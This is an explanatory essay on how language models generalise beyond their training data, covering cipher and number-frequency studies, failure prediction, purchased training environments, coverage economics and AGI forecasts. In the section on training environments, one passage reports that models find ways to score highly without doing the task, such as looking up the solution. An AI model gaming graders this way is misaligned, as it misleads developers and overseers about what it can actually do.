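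One result didn't fit, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from that text, perhaps by including fewer forums. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody can check it without OpenAI's data.

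### The same tasks with a reasoning model

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model's accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

With o1-preview, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But gaps returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers that shift letters by 13 and by 12 equally well when the hidden sentence was probable, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the sentence was improbable. It also wrote far more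 hidden reasoning for the rare cipher and the second-letter task than for their common versions, even though its accuracy was nearly the same.

The predicted direction held for a model with quite different training, but the size of the effect did not. Nobody would have expected a rise from 3% to 99.9% based on how often people join second letters online. The rarity of a task helps predict which of two similar tasks a model will do worse on, but not whether it will fail at either.

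McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that the models can't do them. So once a model gets everything right, it is reasonable to look for the effect in harder versions of the tasks. But if researchers have to keep raising the difficulty to find a gap between common and rare tasks, they may end up finding it only in tasks that hardly anybody needs. Testing newer reasoning models would show whether this is happening.

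### Counting numbers and concepts in the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can count how often a term occurs in it instead of estimating this from other web text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They gave the model two worked examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. It got 36% right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training data than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, it got 88% right, and the gap was 17 points.

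The gap for multiplication probably exaggerates the effect of frequency, because small and round numbers, such as 2 and 10, are both common in text and easy to multiply by. Comparing 24 with 23 is more informative because they are almost the same size. GPT-J was more than 20 points better with 24, the more common number. McCoy and colleagues controlled for size in a similar way when they asked GPT-4 to count letters or words. GPT-4 was much more accurate when the answer was a common number than when it was a rarer neighbour, and in one example it answered 30 whether there were 29 letters or 30.

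In one exception, Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly after eight examples, with very little difference between common and rare numbers. The conversion only requires appending a zero. If a model has a reliable procedure, the frequency of the numbers should not matter, and here it apparently did not. Comparing accuracy on common and rare items could therefore test whether a model has such a procedure, provided the items are equally difficult.

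For images, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often concepts occur in collections of captioned pictures with how well models such as CLIP recognise them. Their title summarises the result, which is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

If going from 1,000 pictures of a concept to 10,000 adds ten points, the next ten points require 100,000. This formula gives a numerical forecast, which the label "out-of-distribution" alone doesn't. But rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A little-known warbler rarely appears in captions and also looks much like other warblers, so extra pictures of it might help less, or more, than the formula suggests.

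### Predicting from difficulty

One can also predict failures without looking at the training data. ADeLe, a method Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to rate each test question on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or quantitative reasoning it needs. A separate program learns from a model's past results which ratings go with correct answers, then predicts how the model will do on other questions. In tests with 15 language models, it predicted results better than programs that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't been trained on.

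One of ADeLe's scales measures how unusual a question is, meaning how unlikely it is to have appeared in books or online. Reductionists would expect this scale to matter a great deal even among questions that are otherwise equally demanding. If it added little to what the other ratings already predict, many failures called out-of-distribution would be failures on hard questions. However, the ratings are a language model's estimates, so a weak effect could also mean that the estimates were poor.

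### Signs inside the model

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that a model was using the right procedure. Most of its experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Earlier research had found that a model does this by checking the price against each bound and combining the results, and had located the internal activity that represents these results.

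To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, Huang and colleagues copied that activity from the new prompt into the model's runs on other prompts, which it normally answered correctly. If its answers changed as expected from the procedure, the model had probably done the comparison properly on the new prompt, so they predicted a correct answer. They scored these predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

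They compared their method with a simpler predictor, the model's confidence in its own answer. On ordinary prompts in dollars, their method scored 0.91 and confidence scored 0.79. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the scores fell to 0.86 and 0.63. Their method was the best predictor for eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt they tried, which included typos, other languages and distracting text.

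This is an advance on explaining failures afterwards, but it falls short of a forecast because researchers have to run the model on the prompt, have access to its internal activity, and know at least part of the procedure beforehand. On ordinary MMLU questions, where they knew only that the questions were multiple-choice, their method did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. The altered prompts also left the underlying task unchanged, so the results provide little evidence about problems for which the model has no procedure.

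In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tried to measure unfamiliarity without knowing the procedure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity with a few features out of thousands. It learns these features from activity on ordinary text, so unfamiliar activity should take more features to describe.

They first trained a small model on children's stories that contained essentially no typos, which made typos out-of-distribution by almost any definition. When they then added typos to new stories, the number of active features rose steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

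Llama 3.1 8B also needed more features for MMLU questions with typos, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words were misspelled. Accuracy also fell from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano. But these models learned from internet text, which is full of typos, so misspelled questions weren't new to them, as they were to the small model. Some typos also remove information, for example by making a technical term hard to identify.

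The feature count doesn't obviously predict how much accuracy a model will lose, either. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when the share of misspelled words went from zero to 5%, and only about 6 more when it went from 5% to 75%. A measure that rises steadily with the number of typos would predict a larger loss over the second range. A better test would be whether the count predicts which questions a model gets wrong among questions of equal difficulty.

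### Models with the same loss and different behaviour

Even complete knowledge of the training distribution would not be enough to predict every failure. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain why with a toy language of strings such as "aabb", which follow two rules. Each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b.

Let $p$ be the true distribution of strings and $q$ the model's. The amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is

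$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A prompt that begins "abaa" breaks the second rule, so every string that starts this way has $p(x)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. One model might continue with "bb", which makes the numbers of a's and b's equal again, and another might add more a's. Both can have a perfect loss on the training distribution, and we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of test data from that distribution.

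Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it prompts that broke the second rule. It still followed the first rule, making the numbers equal, 43.7% of the time, whereas an untrained model never did. They also trained one model with extra examples that showed helpful ways to continue such prompts, and another with misleading examples. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they followed the first rule on these prompts.

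Real training data rarely rule anything out completely, but very improbable prompts have nearly the same effect. Suppose that one kind of prompt has a probability of one in a trillion. One model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. Their expected losses then differ by

$$10^{-12}\times\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001} \approx 7\times10^{-12}$$

which no practical test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning in a simplified setting. However close a model has to be to the training distribution, there is one that is close enough and gets the answer wrong despite a long list of examples in its prompt.

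Prediction may still be possible, because training doesn't pick at random among the models with a low loss. The toy transformer followed the first rule far more often than chance, even though its loss didn't reward this, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the way it was trained. In the modular addition experiments, weight decay led the small networks to replace their memorised answers with a general procedure. To predict what a model will do outside its training data, researchers therefore have to know which solutions its training tends to find, as well as what the data contained.

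### When "out-of-distribution" is a prediction

McCoy and colleagues used the idea of "out-of-distribution" to predict how models would perform on ciphers. So far, the successful predictions mostly concern short, exact tasks, and they are better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at estimating how often a model will fail. For open-ended requests like those in Howard's research, nobody can count the relevant training texts or list the procedures a model would need, so people still mostly use "out-of-distribution" to label failures after they occur.

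Researchers who use these models could test the reductionist explanation. Before sending each request, they would rate how unfamiliar they think it is to the model. A colleague would separately rate how difficult the request is and how much context it leaves out, and a third person would judge the answers without seeing the ratings. The explanation would gain support if, after a few hundred requests, the model failed more often on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones that were equally difficult and equally complete.

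## Whether wider training can replace generalisation, and what follows for forecasts

A lawyer who uses a language model to draft a lease wants the lease to be sound, and doesn't care whether the model saw thousands of similar leases in training. Some people therefore think the dispute between reductionists and optimists matters less than it seems. If developers can train models on most valuable tasks, the models can be very useful even if they generalise poorly. Progress then depends on coverage, the share of valuable tasks that the training data closely represent.

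Suppose a model succeeds at a share $s_{\text{in}}$ of covered tasks and a share $s_{\text{out}}$ of the others. With coverage $c$, its overall success rate is

$$c\,s_{\text{in}} + (1-c)\,s_{\text{out}}$$

If training covers 60% of tasks, and the model succeeds on 90% of covered tasks and 20% of uncovered ones, its overall success rate is 62%. Raising coverage to 90% lifts this to 83%. Matching that through better generalisation alone would require raising success on uncovered tasks from 20% to about 73%. Developers know how to buy data to widen coverage, but nobody has a reliable method for improving generalisation.

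Progress in 2025 fits this view fairly well. Models improved most at what developers had trained them for, such as programming, reading images and doing well on benchmarks, and improved less at much else. One interpretation is that developers brought more tasks into the training distribution while models generalised little further than before. Indices that combine many benchmarks rose quickly that year, but this doesn't establish whether models generalised better, because developers are most likely to train for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks include.

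Covering a benchmark has also become easier. Goel argues that developers no longer need examples of a test to prepare for it, because a description is enough. They can pay people to write suitable tasks, or have a model transform existing data into the right form.

### Training environments built to order

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains how a developer can buy a skill for its model. If the developer wants the model to make better slides, a data company builds a copy of PowerPoint for it to practise in and pays consultants and designers to write a marking guide. The model makes many sets of slides, a grader scores them, and the scores are used to train the model through reinforcement learning. The copy of PowerPoint, with its tasks and grader, is called a training environment.

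Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter, at the companies that build environments and the developers that buy them. Environments for mathematics and programming came first, but demand is growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 tasks.

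Some companies look for models' failures and sell training environments to fix them. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes one that specialises in finance. In August 2026, Halluminate published a test of seven leading models on 88 tasks modelled on real company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51%. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five American developers of closed models are customers. Low scores on a test like this may therefore soon rise, even if models don't get better at generalising.

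The trade in training data is growing fast. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor, which hires experts to produce this data, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. These figures cover all of Mercor's business, so spending on environments alone is lower. Computing still costs far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

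Developers could afford many more environments, but people struggle to make them well. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Models also find ways to score highly without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. The company Mechanize estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of computing during training, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost to make.

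Environments also become less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from tasks it nearly always solves. Wu estimates that his company has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful. He has an interest in saying so, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees also suggested dropping a task once a model solves it about 70% of the time. On the other hand, ChinaTalk points out that having GPT-6 Astra build a slide-making environment may soon be as good an option for a developer as buying one. If models can build and check good environments, covering a new field will become much cheaper.

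### Tasks multiply and go out of date

Goel doubts that training coverage will be enough, because the number of tasks people can describe grows very quickly as their features combine, and everybody wants something slightly different. Whenever a model masters one kind of work, people apply it to new problems and find new gaps.

Suppose office tasks vary across 50 industries, 40 software programs, 30 types of document and 20 house styles. That makes 1.2 million combinations, and covering them all at $2,000 each would cost $2.4 billion. If the rules also differ between 100 countries, there are 120 million combinations and the cost rises to $240 billion. But a model that can combine what it has learned needs practice with only 240 separate items (50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 100).

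The coverage view therefore depends on some generalisation, because covering the economy would be prohibitively expensive if models couldn't combine familiar parts. If they can, coverage might be quite affordable. Experiments on combining separately trained skills have had mixed results, although practice at combining them seems to help. Practitioners also count on some transfer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that training tasks should draw on shared skills.

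Coverage also decays, because laws, prices and software change. If developers add $P$ tasks a year and a share $d$ of the covered tasks goes out of date each year, the number of covered tasks stops growing at

$$C^* = \frac{P}{d}$$

If developers train models on 500,000 new tasks a year and 10% of the tasks already covered go out of date each year, coverage levels off at 5 million tasks. If the economy contained 10 million, training at that rate would never cover more than half of them. Nobody knows the real numbers. Developers could raise this limit by producing tasks faster or by building models that need fewer examples of each change.

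### How people learn a job

People don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases an argument on this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

He says it is pointless to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets if they will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could do 95% of knowledge work, is not close.

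Patel illustrates this with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A worker does perhaps a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge. If training covered 99 of them, it would save a great deal of labour but not fully automate the job, because somebody would still have to step in about once a day.

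Patel's choice between the two cases is too stark, because a model could learn on the job to some extent but need to learn less there if training had already covered the common tools. He accepts that it makes sense to teach widely used software once instead of separately for each customer, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. Developers' purchases of environments show only that they expect the environments to pay off before something better arrives.

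Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as he told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100, and expects the second to have the better career. He says models resemble the first student because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also base training environments on the tests they want models to do well on, perhaps without meaning to, which would explain why models' test scores are more impressive than their economic impact.

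A developer can give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in each of a thousand fields, which no student could manage, so the analogy doesn't refute the coverage view. But it does show how wasteful training this widely is. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 110 million by the age of 15, while developers train large models on tens of thousands of times as much text.

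One explanation is that evolution did part of the training. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he concludes that people have a better method of learning. This may not follow, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning. If he is right, researchers may find that better method.

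Spiesberger and colleagues, who studied soft contamination, doubt that even perfect interpolation would amount to OOD generalisation. A model could handle every case that lies between known examples and still have no relevant examples to draw on when, say, a new disease appears. A defender of coverage can answer that doctors will treat the first patients and their records will become training data. In that case, people would do new work until there were enough examples for models to take over.

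### What training alone cannot reach

Some questions remain out of reach however much developers train. Wang and colleagues call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling. For a set $\Theta$ of parameter settings, the inputs a model can handle are

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \text{some } \theta' \in \Theta \text{ gives } \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)] \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $f_{\theta'}$ is the model with settings $\theta'$, $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ is the error one will tolerate. The ceiling is this set when $\Theta$ contains every setting that developers could reach in practice. Questions about yesterday's news or a company's private files lie beyond it, because the answers were in no data the developers had.

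However, the formula allows different settings for each input, and some setting would give the right answer to almost any single question by luck. What the formula implies therefore depends on which settings count as reachable, and Wang and colleagues don't define that precisely. Their basic point still holds, because training can't supply a fact that nobody has put into the data.

A system can get past the ceiling if it can look things up, use tools or ask someone. If $\mathcal{T}$ stands for these resources, its reach becomes

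$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta_{\text{feasible}}) \cup \mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{T})$$

where the second set contains whatever the resources make possible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is true by definition. In practice, it means that a search index updated every day extends what the system can answer without any new training.

A system with a reliable checker can also attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes, but it still can't solve a problem if the model never produces a correct answer.

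Search and tools reduce what training has to cover. A model that can find and apply a new tax law doesn't need practice with every tax law, but it still has to apply a law it has never seen. Access to the right information wasn't enough in Halluminate's benchmark. In one task, agents had 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes to work from. Shao reports that agents across the benchmark left out required changes or relied on terms that later messages had replaced.

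### How transfer affects the pace of progress

If skills transfer widely, AI progress in programming and mathematics will carry over to the rest of the economy. Developers can generate checkable problems in those fields almost without limit, so the pace will depend mainly on computing power and how well they use it. If skills don't transfer, AI will improve in each field only after someone builds training tasks for it, and the pace will depend on how fast people can make data. The transfer experiments so far suggest something in between.

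Progress can be fast even if transfer is weak. Suppose the economy contains 10 million tasks that each need their own training, and developers produce training data for 500,000 of them in the first year. At a constant rate, covering them all takes 20 years. If output doubles every year, it takes less than five years. Even with a billion tasks, it takes about eleven years at that growth rate. The growth rate of data production therefore matters more than the number of tasks, at least if tasks don't go out of date quickly.

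A billion tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 trillion. That is far beyond current spending, but Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so it could still be worth paying. It is harder to say whether enough experts could do the work, or whether models could do most of it for them.

If skills transfer widely, models should improve at many kinds of work at about the same time, including work nobody trained them for. If skills transfer little, models should improve first at work that is valuable and easy to grade. Anyone who extrapolates benchmark scores to the whole economy assumes either that skills transfer or that training will expand to cover other work at a similar pace.

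### Whether training can cover AI research

AI research could be an exception. If training can cover it, automated researchers might find a way of learning that needs far less data. The difficulty of covering everything else would then matter less.

AI research may be easier to cover with training than most work, because it happens on computers and developers employ the experts. Barber and Denain say that having these experts is one reason some developers build environments themselves. Parts of AI research can also be scored automatically, such as an existing task to train a small language model as fast as possible.

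Patel finds the plan very implausible. People have looked for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's basic learning abilities will find it. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make slides, so developers who pay for such training must expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

The spending on slides is weak evidence, since developers also need products to sell in the meantime. A system may also be able to discover a way of learning that it doesn't use itself, as Astra found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. But a computer could check those proofs at once, while researchers may need an expensive training run to test a new way of learning, and what works in a small model may fail in a large one.

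Developers report rapid progress in automating AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

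The independent evidence is less favourable, since the original authors rejected the agents' results in both case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. The companies' reports could still be accurate if training has covered engineering better than research judgement. The agents in those studies also used models older than Astra.

### Predictions from 2024 and 2025

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) makes the link between generalisation and forecasts explicit. It defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. If language models can't do this, and neither larger models nor added tools solve the problem, then dangerous AGI is at least one breakthrough away. If there is no fundamental obstacle, Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI systems will do the work of AI researchers by 2027 becomes much more plausible.

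The post gave a 65% chance that the current approach, with tools, would reach original AI research, though its author would have wanted very good odds before betting on it. A later note said that o1-preview's results on disguised Blocksworld problems should make readers significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. The debate has since shifted from reasoning to learning. Patel, for instance, accepts that models have made great progress in reasoning but now sees learning on the job as the main obstacle.

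*A Bear Case* (2025) took a more pessimistic view. It describes models as competent only on problems whose solutions were in the training data and on closely similar problems. The table compares its main predictions with what had happened by late 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | Late for the hardest problems, which models mastered in 2026 |
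| The models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in benchmark scores | Wrong about GPT-6 Astra, which proved open conjectures |
| Agents would improve too slowly at staying on course in complex projects | Doubtful: Claude wrote a compiler that can build Linux, but new features often broke old ones |
| Reports of innovations by AI would prove misleading or cherry-picked | Right about some early claims; wrong about the proofs of Erdős problems that Bloom had chosen in advance |
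| Reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where answers are easy to check | Unsettled |
| AGI would need a different approach, probably found in the 2030s | Still open |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. In late 2025, the best models had solved about 12% of that tier. The prediction about GPT-6 was about the benefits of larger pretraining runs, and outsiders don't know how much of Astra's progress came from pretraining.

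*A Bear Case* also made an exception: if mathematics were "solved", that might invalidate its remaining predictions. Astra solved only five of Bloom's 68 problems, so mathematics is hardly solved, but the post set no threshold, and people can now argue about whether the exception applies. The failed predictions mostly concern work that a program or a proof checker can test. The central claim is about work that is harder to check, and it has not yet been clearly tested.

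### What each forecast assumes

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target assumes that training can cover research, including choosing questions and interpreting ambiguous results. The target doesn't require skills to transfer from mathematics to law or medicine. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 assumes that larger models keep gaining general ability and that no missing ingredient holds them back.

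Patel wrote in December 2025 that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, and that he expected AGI within a decade or two. His forecast assumes that most jobs depend on such learning and that automated researchers won't develop it much sooner. *A Bear Case* likewise assumes that reinforcement learning can't master the search for better methods, because the results are too hard to check. A forecast of steady progress from one occupation to the next assumes that the cost of training tasks falls faster than work changes.

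Even if today's models can't generalise well, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away. One reply to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that if language models lack some important ingredient, smaller systems that have it could be competitive, and very capable AI could arrive sooner than the trends suggest. *A Bear Case* expects the new approach in the 2030s but doesn't rule out its arrival tomorrow. Doubts about generalisation therefore make the date of AGI more uncertain and, on most accounts, later.
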